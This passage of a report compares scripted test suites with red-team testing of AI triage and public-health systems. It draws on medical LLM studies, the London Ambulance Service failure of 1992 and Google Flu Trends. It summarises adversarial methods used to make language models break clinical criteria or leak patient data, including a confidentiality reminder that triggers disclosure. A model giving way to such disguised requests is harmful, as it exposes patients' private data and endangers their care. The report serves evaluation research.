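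Pan and colleagues addressed some of these objections in a second experiment. They used 192 cases from HealthBench, a suite of open-ended health questions with criteria written by physicians, such as a requirement to send the patient to an emergency department. They tested the six models with the best initial scores. For each case, the program picked a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the prompt once to try to make the model break it. This worked 76% of the time on average. Repeated attempts and inverted questions can't explain the result, because the program had only one attempt per case and used only narrative distraction, cognitive bait and physiological impossibility. The automated judge agreed with physicians on 189 of 197 test items.

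The two kinds of test also ranked the models differently. OpenAI's o3 had the highest initial HealthBench score, at 42%. But under attack, the differences between the six models were small enough to be due to chance, so choosing o3 for its score would not have given a hospital a more robust model.

The study compared the models with one another, not with clinicians, so it does not show whether clinicians would fail too. The physicians who reviewed the altered questions checked whether they had valid answers, which is easier than answering them without seeing the key. Clinicians are also influenced by colleagues' opinions and recent cases, and some would surely leave an item off an inverted list. Without their results, nobody can say how much of the 94% reflects a weakness of language models and how much reflects hard or awkward questions. Giving physicians the same altered questions would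 help settle this.

All 16 models date from June 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to the newer models that hospitals are considering in late 2026. Pan and colleagues ran the exam attack again in January 2026, but only on three of the same models. The results were stable over three runs, with average failure rates of 77% for o3, 90% for Qwen3-32B and 99.7% for MedGemma. An attack on 100 questions cost about $8 to $12, so a hospital could easily afford to run one on the model it plans to use.

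### Failures that needed little or no attack

In the privacy part of the same study, ordinary requests were enough to cause most failures. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that would break US or European privacy law if the model followed them, for example by including too much patient information in a message. Without any attack, 15 models broke the rules in 86% of cases on average. Adding an instruction to comply with the privacy laws reduced this to 67%. A scripted suite would have caught all of these failures if someone had thought to include the requests.

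The attack then used four kinds of disguise on the models that had responded best to the instruction. The most successful was a reminder to keep the patient's information confidential, placed in the same request that would disclose it. This worked in 49% of cases, compared with 27% for making the request vaguer. A tester writing a privacy suite would probably not expect such a reminder to lead to a leak.

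The study's bias tests instead measured whether a recommendation changed when the program altered a detail that should not matter. Adding one sentence that appealed to a common bias, such as deference to a senior colleague, changed 81% of the recommendations. Changing the patient's identity, for example to a very low-income or a Hispanic patient, changed 24%. For each question, the program chose the identity label that seemed most likely to change the answer. The 24% result therefore shows that some label often mattered, but not which groups got worse recommendations or by how much. To learn that, testers need a scripted suite that applies every label to every case.

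### Exploratory testing of a text editor

Software researchers have compared scripted testing more directly with exploratory testing, which is adaptive like red teaming but not hostile. Exploratory testing and red teaming still overlap, since the testers in these experiments also had instructions to try invalid inputs and mistakes a user might make.

Three experiments compared exploratory testing with testing that followed test cases the testers had written themselves. All three used jEdit, a text editor to which the researchers had added faults. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) summarises the first experiment, from 2007, and reports a replication. *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) reports the third.

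| | 2007 experiment | Itkonen and Mäntylä | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students and 24 professionals |
| Time allowed | 90 minutes for each method, with test cases written beforehand | No limit | 90 minutes, including writing the test cases |
| Defects per tester, exploratory | 7.04 | 5.47 | 8.34 |
| Defects per tester, scripted | 6.37 | 6.06 | 1.83 |
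| Statistically significant difference | No | No | Yes |

The results conflict mainly because the researchers counted the time for writing test cases differently. In the 2007 experiment, students spent an average of about seven hours preparing test cases before the 90-minute test session began. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, the scripted testers had to write and run their tests within the 90 minutes, so they had less time to use the editor. They found 64 defects in total, while the same number of exploratory testers found 292. That result shows what people can find in 90 minutes when they start without test cases, but it is weak evidence about a suite that already exists.

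Itkonen and Mäntylä found that exploratory testing took 4.6 hours per student and scripted testing took 19.5, including 14.1 to write the tests. Exploratory testing was far more efficient for a single round, but a call centre may run its suite after every update. If a computer ran the tests, four rounds of exploratory testing would take more hours than writing the suite once, although rerunning the same tests would mostly check for old faults.

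In the replication, the students found 46 different defects in all, 40 of them by exploratory testing and 44 by scripted testing. So both methods found 38 of these, exploration alone found two, and scripts alone found six. This overlap matters more than the averages for deciding whether to use both methods. On this evidence, they find largely the same defects if enough people use them. An individual student found only about six defects with each method, so a single tester would miss most of them either way. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite an earlier review of experiments, which concluded that combining testers finds more defects than combining techniques.

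The overlap may be smaller elsewhere. Afzal and colleagues cite a student experiment that compared reviews, systematic testing and unplanned testing of software specifications. More than one technique found the same defect in only 44% of cases.

In their own experiment, exploratory testers did particularly well on defects that required a combination of inputs.

| What it takes to trigger the defect | Found by exploratory testing | Found by scripted testing |
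|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as the defect is immediately visible | 73 | 22 |
| One input | 117 | 27 |
| Two inputs together | 72 | 11 |
| Three or more inputs together | 30 | 2 |

The scripted column adds up to 62, not 64, in the paper's own breakdown. Exploratory testing found more defects in every row, from about three times as many visible defects to 15 times as many defects that needed at least three inputs. The scripted testers may not have had time to write complicated cases. Severe or critical defects made up 45% of what the exploratory testers found, compared with 26% for the scripted testers. In the 2007 experiment, where the scripts were ready beforehand, the types of defect did not differ significantly between the methods.

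Both methods produced false alarms. In the replication, students submitted an average of 2.9 invalid defect reports with scripted testing and 1.8 with exploratory testing. People running a scripted test can therefore report defects that don't exist, even when the expected result is written down.

These experiments are only partly relevant to automated decision systems. A text editor has a manual that says what each command should do, and most of its faults are easy to reproduce. A call-priority system must handle an unlimited variety of descriptions, and physicians may disagree about the right answer. A red team might have a larger advantage there because more inputs are unforeseen, but it would also have more trouble showing that it had found a fault.

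### Which method is likelier to find each failure

For several important kinds of failure, such as small differences between groups, none of these published experiments compares the two methods directly, so the choice has to rest on how the methods work. Suppose the call-priority software gives women a lower priority than men with identical symptoms in 2% of cases. A suite of 2,000 paired descriptions would include about 40 such cases. Paramedics who tried 50 pairs would see about one on average, and would have little reason to suspect a pattern.

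Red teams have the advantage in finding failures caused by deliberate gaming. Callers might learn that the phrase "can't breathe" brings an ambulance sooner and use it for a sprained ankle. A scripted suite can include tricks its writers already know, but a red team can look for new ones and change its approach when the software starts to ask follow-up questions.

Both methods can miss an error in the specification. Software that follows a faulty guideline will pass a scripted suite based on it, as in the example of the heart attack felt mainly in the jaw. It will also pass the red team's tests if the judges use the guideline to decide what counts as a failure. Someone has to question the guideline, and a paramedic who is allowed to do that is more likely to do it than a program that compares priorities.

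In the table, "reasoning alone" marks the entries that no experiment described above has tested, even indirectly.

| Failure | Likelier to find it | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary cases | Scripted suite sampled from real use | Common inputs appear as often as they do in practice | Reasoning alone, including the calculations by Frankl and colleagues. With no suite prepared, exploratory testers found more of even the obvious defects in 90 minutes (Afzal and colleagues). |
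| Small differences between groups | Scripted suite of paired cases | Every case gets every label, and there are enough pairs to show a pattern | Indirect. Changing the patient's identity altered 24% of recommendations, but the program chose the labels (Pan and colleagues). Tests of triage systems with paired cases give more direct evidence. |
| Regressions | Scripted suite | Testers can rerun exactly the same cases after every change | Reasoning alone. Afzal and colleagues suggest that exploratory testing suits this task poorly, but did not test it. |
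| Unforeseen inputs | Red team | Testers can follow up a surprising response | Mixed. Exploratory testers found 30 defects that needed three or more inputs, compared with two for scripts (Afzal and colleagues). Without a time limit, the methods found similar numbers of defects overall (Itkonen and Mäntylä). |
| Pressure over several turns | Red team | Each message can respond to the last answer | Indirect. Some models failed only after several rounds, but each round went back to the original question (Pan and colleagues). |
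| Deliberate gaming | Red team | Testers can imitate someone who keeps trying until a trick works | Indirect. Disguised requests got past models that had instructions to obey privacy law, but a fixed list could have included the same disguises (Pan and colleagues). |
| Wrong specification | Neither, unless the testers may challenge the specification | Both methods may use the faulty rule to judge the output | Reasoning alone. |

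## What has testing shown about systems for emergency calls and triage?

Software can make or recommend four kinds of decision in emergency services. Call-takers decide how urgent a call is, and dispatchers decide which vehicle to send. In the emergency department, a nurse or physician decides how long each arriving patient can wait. In mass-casualty triage, such as after a train crash or a bombing, the first medics on the scene choose whom to treat first.

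Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, describe the five triage categories that Hong Kong's public hospitals use. Staff aim to treat category 3 patients within 30 minutes and category 4 patients within 120, so under-triage by one level can add 90 minutes to a deteriorating patient's wait, while over-triage makes crowding worse.

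Error rates also depend on what the testers count as an error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. The lowest figure may come from counting only errors that could cause harm.

A scripted suite scores each case separately, which makes over-triage look less harmful than it can be in practice. Suppose the invented call centre has ten ambulances and each job takes an hour, so its crews can handle ten calls an hour. On an ordinary evening, eight callers an hour need an ambulance, and the software causes little delay if it sends one more unnecessarily. During a storm, ten callers an hour need one, and the software unnecessarily sends two more. The queue grows by two callers an hour, so eight people are waiting after four hours, even if the software rates each description exactly as it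 did in the test.

Storms and train crashes are also rare, so the centre has few records to base test cases on. A realistic script would need dozens of people reporting the same crash from different places, crews who forget to report that they are free, and a radio network that drops messages. Whoever writes the script has to think of these combinations beforehand.

### Agreement with physicians in Thessaloniki

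Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested seven language models on 39,375 emergency-department cases from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. They compared the models' answers with the triage level that one of 25 physicians had given each patient on arrival, using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The models received the patient's age and symptoms, plus any vital signs and level of consciousness that the physician had recorded.

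| Model | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Average bias | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 59.4% | 0.467 | −0.22 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | −0.38 | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | −0.46 | 3.8% |
| Qwen | 36.7% | 0.304 | −0.67 | 7.6% |
| Grok | 34.2% | 0.261 | −0.74 | 7.1% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | −0.26 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | −0.15 | 3.8% |

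(The abstract gives 61.7% for both DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4, which the detailed results contradict.)

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the version used here, a two-level error counts four times as much as a one-level error. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 Instant matched the physicians about equally often, but Gemini's much higher kappa suggests that its errors were smaller.

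A negative bias means that the model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. GPT-5 Instant had the bias closest to zero but the worst kappa, because under-triage and over-triage cancel out in an average. A hospital that chose a model by its average bias would therefore have picked one that identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians admitted.

Nedos and colleagues excluded answers that were in the wrong format or named a clinic that didn't exist. Those answers would also be failures in a working department. Counting them as wrong lowers DeepSeek's exact agreement from 59.4% to about 54%, though DeepSeek still comes first.

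A mismatch doesn't prove that the model was wrong. The physician saw the patient, while the model had only the written record, and the physician may have made the mistake. *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors* (Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), a German study of 124 cases, reports a weighted kappa of 0.82 between two experienced triage instructors. The comparison is rough because that study used another triage scale, but it suggests that a kappa of 1 is unrealistic and that the best model in Thessaloniki fell well short of the agreement between trained people.

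A red team could have started from the weakest results. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model at choosing a clinic, but it often misrouted patients who belonged in the shock room, where staff treat the most unstable cases, and sent many of them to internal medicine. Testers could take one of these cases, add or remove one vital sign at a time, and find out which ones lead the model to choose the shock room.

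### Two oracles for the same patients

Wong and Wong checked their system against expert opinion and what later happened to the patients. The system looks up relevant parts of Hong Kong's triage guideline and similar past cases before it chooses a triage category. For 236 visits, two senior nurses who didn't know the original category assigned each a new one, and a third settled disagreements. The system matched their consensus in 80.2% of cases, compared with 54.2% for the same language model without the lookup. Over-triage was 28.8% without the lookup and 12.7% with it. Under-triage was 1.7% without it and 1.3% with it, a difference of one patient.

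For 226 of the visits, the researchers also knew the later course of the illness. Judging by that, 130 patients had been at high risk. The system recognised 124 of them, and the nurses who first saw the patients recognised 117.

The second result shows a limit of the Thessaloniki design. If Wong and Wong had used the first nurses' categories as the oracle, the system would have been marked wrong each time it correctly identified one of the 13 high-risk patients the nurses missed. But the margin was only seven patients, all from one hospital. Treatment may also have changed the patients' outcomes, as it can with any outcome oracle.

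### Dialogues written by a model that knew the answer

Triage usually begins with a conversation, but hospitals seldom record it, so Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) used invented dialogues in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*. They took 1,000 real emergency-department records, 200 from each level of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turn each into a short Arabic dialogue between a nurse and a pilgrim on the Hajj. Another model, GPT-5.2, then assigned each case an ESI level, first from the record alone and then from the record and the dialogue. The study counted the level a nurse had given the real patient as correct.

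The dialogues seemed to improve triage considerably. Among the 400 patients at levels 1 and 2, under-triage fell from 68.5% to 5.5%. Accuracy at level 1 rose from 9.5% to 93.0%.

However, GPT-4.1 had the correct level when it wrote each dialogue. Its instructions described how patients at each level behave. A level 1 patient might be unconscious, with a bystander answering for them, while a level 5 patient mainly wanted reassurance. Dialogues for levels 1 and 2 also had to be shorter. GPT-4.1 was not allowed to state the level, but GPT-5.2 could have inferred it from who was speaking and how long the dialogue was.

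The researchers checked 50 dialogues and found that about 36% of the clinical details came straight from the record and the other 64% were rewordings of it. If the dialogues added no clinical facts, most of the gain is more likely to come from a leaked label than from better evidence about the patient. Two emergency nurses came close to the reference levels in 50 cases, but they had read the same dialogues, so their agreement doesn't rule out a leak.

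Albalawi and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogues were based on the correct labels and may not reflect real conversations. A red team could test for the leak by giving GPT-4.1 the record of a level 1 patient with the label changed to 4. If GPT-5.2 then answered 4, it would be following the label rather than the illness. A second set of dialogues written without the labels would show how much of the improvement remains.

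The overall under-triage rate of 6.4% also comes from an artificial mix of patients. Level 5 cases made up a fifth of the test but only 0.26% of visits in the source database.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public. Within days, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 30 medical scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements such as laboratory results. The researchers ran all 60 versions under 16 conditions, which produced 960 answers. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something like poor transport made it hard to get care.

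Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answer on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They agreed closely before they compared answers. For half of the 60 versions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels as correct.

The most widely reported result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%). Those responses covered only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* breaks the figure down.

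| Emergency | Under-triaged with measurements | Under-triaged with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the four textbook emergencies in the bottom row separately. Including them would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses emergencies in use, because neither set of illnesses follows the operational profile. The contrast between the rows is more informative. Like the three systems in the oncology telephone-triage study, ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs, but it had trouble when the danger lay in how the illness would progress. In the asthma case, it often identified a warning sign and then gave reasons to discount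 it, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

The prompt may have affected the answers, because it required one letter and told the system to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 versions on six other models, without the changes in race, sex and circumstances. They compared the original prompt with a rewrite in a patient's own words, which the models answered either freely or with one letter. Two language models converted the free answers to the four-level scale. The table shows how many of 12 responses sent the patient to the emergency department.

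| Emergency | Original prompt, one letter | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6, depending on the judge | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8, depending on the judge | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

All the free answers that counted as under-triage had been converted to "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their ketones were high or they couldn't test them. The scale has no level for such advice. Across all 60 versions, about 60% of the free answers made the decision depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

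The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it answered freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. A tester who used only one format would have reached the opposite conclusion about Gemini from a tester who used the other.

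These results cast doubt on the 52% figure, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health triages safely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test that product, and they point out that each format produced new answers, so the advice may have changed along with its score. The symptoms-only asthma case remains a problem in every format. Either all the models make the same mistake or the three physicians set the level too high. The one clinician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think that emergency care was the only defensible answer. More physicians would have to judge that case to establish which explanation is right.

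A red team could have continued the conversation by reporting a high ketone reading, claiming to have no test strips, or insisting that they felt better, to see whether the advice changed as it should. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a scripted version, with the patient's replies written in advance, and call it the most important missing experiment in this field.

Ramaswamy and colleagues followed up one surprising result much as a red team would. In one scenario, a man had thought about taking a lot of pills. When he reported only symptoms, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the prompt also included normal laboratory results, it appeared in none. The researchers tried five more scenarios with suicidal thoughts. Across all seven, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions. The original suite scored urgency, so a tester who looked only at those scores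 would have missed this failure.

### Changing only the patient's social label

Detecting differences between groups requires many more cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, but their data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more. In the ketoacidosis case that included measurements, the system under-triaged one of eight white patients and four of eight Black patients. If race made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

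Omar, Soffer and colleagues used a far larger suite in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the published 2025 version presented 1,000 emergency-department cases to nine models. Each case appeared in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description, and the models produced more than 1.7 million outputs.

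The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often when the patient was labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. All nine models showed this pattern.

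This metamorphic test checks only whether an irrelevant label changes the model's recommendation, so it can't show which recommendation was right. If the model sends a patient to urgent care only when the case describes the patient as homeless, it may be over-triaging the labeled case or under-triaging the unlabeled one. Researchers would need a panel's judgment or recorded outcomes to determine which.

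A red team would have tried too few pairs to measure these differences, but it could have looked for less obvious cues. Real callers seldom state their income or sexuality, though an address, an accent in a transcript or a mention of a shelter can suggest them. Testers could also check whether a label has more effect after several exchanges. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the investigators plan to simulate multi-step conversations.

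### Alerts during cardiac-arrest calls

All of these tests measured the software's answers, but in practice a person often decides whether to act on them. A Danish trial shows how much that decision matters.

Dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest from what the caller says, so that the caller can start chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen, and judged it by whether each patient had in fact had a cardiac arrest. The model recognised 85.0% of confirmed arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers working without it. It also raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

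The model looked like a clear improvement on sensitivity alone. The researchers then randomised the calls it had flagged, so that dispatchers saw the alert in about half of them. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it. The difference of 2.6 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly seven points.

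Dispatchers did better here than their overall 77.5% because the trial included only calls the model had flagged, which were probably easier to recognise, so the alert could add little to most of them. Dispatchers may also have learned to distrust a warning that was wrong more than four times out of five, but the trial's main result doesn't show whether they did. A red team could test this in a simulated night shift by varying the number of false alarms and recording when dispatchers stop responding.

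### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

Software can also fail because of the service around it. On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began using a new computer system to dispatch ambulances across the whole city. The system tracked the vehicles and chose which one to send. It needed nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether its crew was free.

The software didn't get accurate status information because crews pressed their status buttons late or in the wrong order, and some radio messages failed to arrive. It then sent ambulances that were not the nearest, or sent two to the same patient. It produced a warning for each problem it couldn't resolve, and the warnings piled up faster than staff could deal with them, which slowed the system further. People who had waited too long rang again and added to the load. On the afternoon of 27 October, the service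 went back to a partly manual method.

The official *Report of the Inquiry into the London Ambulance Service* (1993) concluded that the computer had largely done what its designers intended on those two days and had not failed in a technical sense, but that the design was badly flawed. Nobody had fully considered what would happen if the data were inaccurate or incomplete, and the service had not tested the system adequately before relying on it.

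The dispatch system could have passed a scripted suite that used correct vehicle positions, because each of its decisions was reasonable given the data. Even a suite with some wrong positions might have missed the failure if the testers reset the system after each case. The damage came from a loop in which bad data caused delays, delays caused repeat calls, and repeat calls left staff less time to correct the data. To reproduce that loop, testers would have had to run the whole control room under a heavy load and let the errors build up.

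On 4 November the system did fail technically. A programmer had left in code that used a little memory each time the system sent out a vehicle and never released it. After about three weeks the memory ran out, the system stopped, and the backup server did not take over. A scripted test could have caught this fault, but only if it had generated several weeks' worth of dispatches without a restart. A three-day red-team exercise would probably have missed it unless someone had thought to monitor memory use.

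### When trusted experts disagree

The inquiry could say what the London system should have done, but in mass-casualty triage, experienced people may disagree about the right decision even when they have the same information. One medic may treat the most badly injured patient first, while another may choose someone with a better chance of survival.

In 2022 the US defence research agency DARPA announced In the Moment, a programme on triage decisions in small military units and after mass-casualty events. The programme starts from the assumption that trusted people disagree about these decisions and that no agreed correct answer exists, so a conventional scripted suite has nothing to score a system's answers against.

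DARPA's approach is to identify the attributes that guide trusted decision-makers, such as how they weigh risk, and build software that matches a particular person's attributes. In the planned evaluation, triage professionals will see decisions made by people, by software matched to a person and by ordinary software, without knowing which is which, and then say which decision-maker they would be willing to delegate to.

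This evaluation measures whether professionals would trust whoever made the decision, instead of whether the decision was right. Testers can collect data on trust, but professionals can trust someone who is wrong, so the evaluation would not detect a mistake that most of the profession shares.

A more familiar solution is to accept several answers, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with their borderline cases. Only three of 480 responses to those cases were less urgent than the physicians would accept. But where the physicians accepted either "within 24 to 48 hours" or "go to the emergency department now", ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. Both answers passed, so the researchers could detect this tendency to recommend waiting only by counting how often the system chose each one.

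They also found that a remark from a friend or relative could change the system's recommendation. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Most of these shifts stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable, so a pass-or-fail score would have missed them too. A useful compromise for the call centre is to fail any answer that no panel member would defend and, for the rest, to report how often the software picks the lower priority.

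### Scripted and unannounced exercises

Emergency services rehearsed rare events long before they used language models. In the United States, many follow the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). Its exercises range from tabletop discussions to full-scale operations with vehicles and people playing the injured.

The central document in a large HSEEP exercise is the master scenario events list, a timetable of scripted events, called injects, and the actions planners expect from participants. At 10:05, for example, a controller might telephone the call centre to report a derailed train, and the planners might expect the supervisor to declare a major incident within five minutes. Evaluators compare what they see with guides written beforehand.

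The method is similar to a scripted test suite, except that the events happen in sequence to people who are already busy, so an early mistake can make a later task harder. An exercise can expose a loop like the one in London if the planners let it run. HSEEP also allows for contingency injects, which a controller uses when participants don't take the expected action and the exercise would otherwise stall. For example, if the supervisor forgets to declare a major incident, a controller might ring to ask whether one is under way. This keeps an expensive exercise on schedule, but it also interrupts a failure that might have continued in a real emergency.

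Staff who know the date of an exercise can prepare for it, for example by bringing in extra people, rereading the plan or checking the backup system. An unannounced exercise shows how the service performs on an ordinary day. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases Using Unannounced Mystery Patient Drills* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 such drills in 49 New York City emergency departments, which measured how often and how quickly staff followed the hospitals' procedures for infectious patients. Actors walked in with symptoms and a travel history that suggested measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory infection. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of the drills. The typical time from arrival to isolation was 8.5 minutes, with a range of one to 57 minutes.

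These drills were unannounced but still scripted. In an adversarial exercise, someone changes the plan in response to what the participants do. If the call centre handles the derailment well, the red team might report a second train at a station with a similar name, or have 20 people describe the first crash as if each had seen a different one. If the supervisor switches to paper, the team might delay the messages between rooms. The exercise would test both the call-priority software and the people who are supposed to notice its errors.

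Such an exercise can harm real patients if it ties up call-takers or sends an ambulance to an invented crash. The centre should use a copy of the system and extra staff, and agree in advance on who can stop the exercise. It still doesn't have to tell the operators what will go wrong. To learn from the London failure, the centre could run several weeks of simulated dispatches through the copy without a restart, then let the red team delay updates to the vehicle positions while calls keep coming in.

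## What has testing shown about systems used in public health?

A call-priority system decides about one caller at a time, and the call centre can often find out within days whether a decision was badly wrong. Public health agencies make decisions about whole populations, such as when to warn of an outbreak, who gets a scarce vaccine first or what advice to publish. If software wrongly leaves 0.5% of people off a vaccination list, it misses two people at a clinic with 400 patients and 10,000 in a region of 2 million. Software errors also tend to add up, because every clinic using the same software makes the same mistake, whereas some of the separate mistakes made by individual doctors cancel out.

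Outcomes may take months to appear, and people react to the system in the meantime. If a forecast of a severe flu season persuades more people to get vaccinated, the season may turn out mild. A tester who compares the forecast with the outcome will mark the forecast wrong, although it may have correctly predicted what would have happened without the warning.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many doctor visits in the United States were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes figures for the same visits, typically with a two-week delay. Google's estimates came sooner, and writers on big data often held them up as an example to follow.

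Google built the first version of Google Flu Trends by choosing, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC, as Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues explain in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). With so many terms, some will match by chance. If only one irrelevant term in 100,000 did so, there would be 500 of them. The developers removed some of these, including searches about high school basketball, which, like flu, has its season in winter. But the model still relied partly on signs of winter, and it missed the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

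Google updated the model that year. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. It overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that the model's estimates were more than double the CDC's. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures and the time of year would have been more accurate, with an average error of 0.311 compared with 0.486 for Google's model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data did contain some useful information.

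### Why tests on past seasons missed the problem

Lazer and colleagues distinguish two ways the link between searches and illness can break. In "blue team" dynamics, the provider changes the system that produces the data. In "red team" dynamics, the people whose behaviour the system measures manipulate the data for their own gain, so "red team" does not refer to testers here.

"The Parable of Google Flu: Traps in Big Data Analysis" suggests that much of Google Flu Trends' overestimation of flu came from "blue-team dynamics", or changes a company makes to the service that generates the data. Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone. It had announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Suppose 1,000 people with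 flu search for a treatment in a normal week. If the new suggestions lead another 500 people with colds to make the same search, the model counts 1,500 searches and may raise its estimate by half, although nobody else has flu.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, tracked the model's errors closely. But Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders couldn't check whether they included these searches. The usual rival explanation, that alarming news coverage made healthy people search for flu, may account for some of the error in the winter of 2012–13 but can't easily explain two years of overestimates.

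Lazer and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had manipulated Google Flu Trends. They say manipulation does happen on Twitter, because companies and political campaigns know that journalists watch what is trending. A firm that sold flu remedies might have had a similar motive if health agencies had started to order supplies based on Google's estimates.

Developers test a model on past seasons by fitting it to part of the old data and comparing its estimates for the remaining weeks with the official figures. The searches from those weeks would have come from much the same search engine as the others, before the later changes to its design, and from people who had no reason to manipulate an estimate that nobody was using yet. A good result would therefore not show whether the estimates would stay accurate after the search engine changed or once people had a reason to manipulate them.

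Google could have continued the test after launch, because the CDC supplied a figure to check each estimate against about two weeks later. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and the weeks were independent, the chance of eight overestimates in a row would be 1 in 256. The weeks were not independent, since one week's error helped predict the next week's, but a weekly check would have revealed that fault too.

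Testers could also have prepared for changes that hadn't happened. A scripted test could increase the number of treatment searches by 50%, keep everything else the same and record how much the estimate changes. A red team could work out how many false searches it takes to double the estimate for one city, or ask the search engineers what they plan to change next.

Google changed the model again in October 2013, but a preliminary analysis of the following season by Lazer and colleagues suggested that the problem remained, according to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*. Testers of newer outbreak models should record each forecast before anyone knows the outcome. They should give the model only the data that were available on the day of the forecast, because agencies often correct their counts later. They should also compare its forecasts with a simple projection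 from old figures, which Google's model failed to beat.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, a formula at Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, failed on its first day of use. The hospital had 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine and used the formula to decide which staff should get them first. People had written the formula's rules without using machine learning. It gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020), and prioritized those with the highest scores.

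The score depended on age, state health guidelines and the employee's job. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) points out that two of the job factors, the prevalence of COVID-19 and the percentage of positive tests, look oddly similar. The first list included only seven of about 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating COVID-19 patients. Their chief residents complained that it included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

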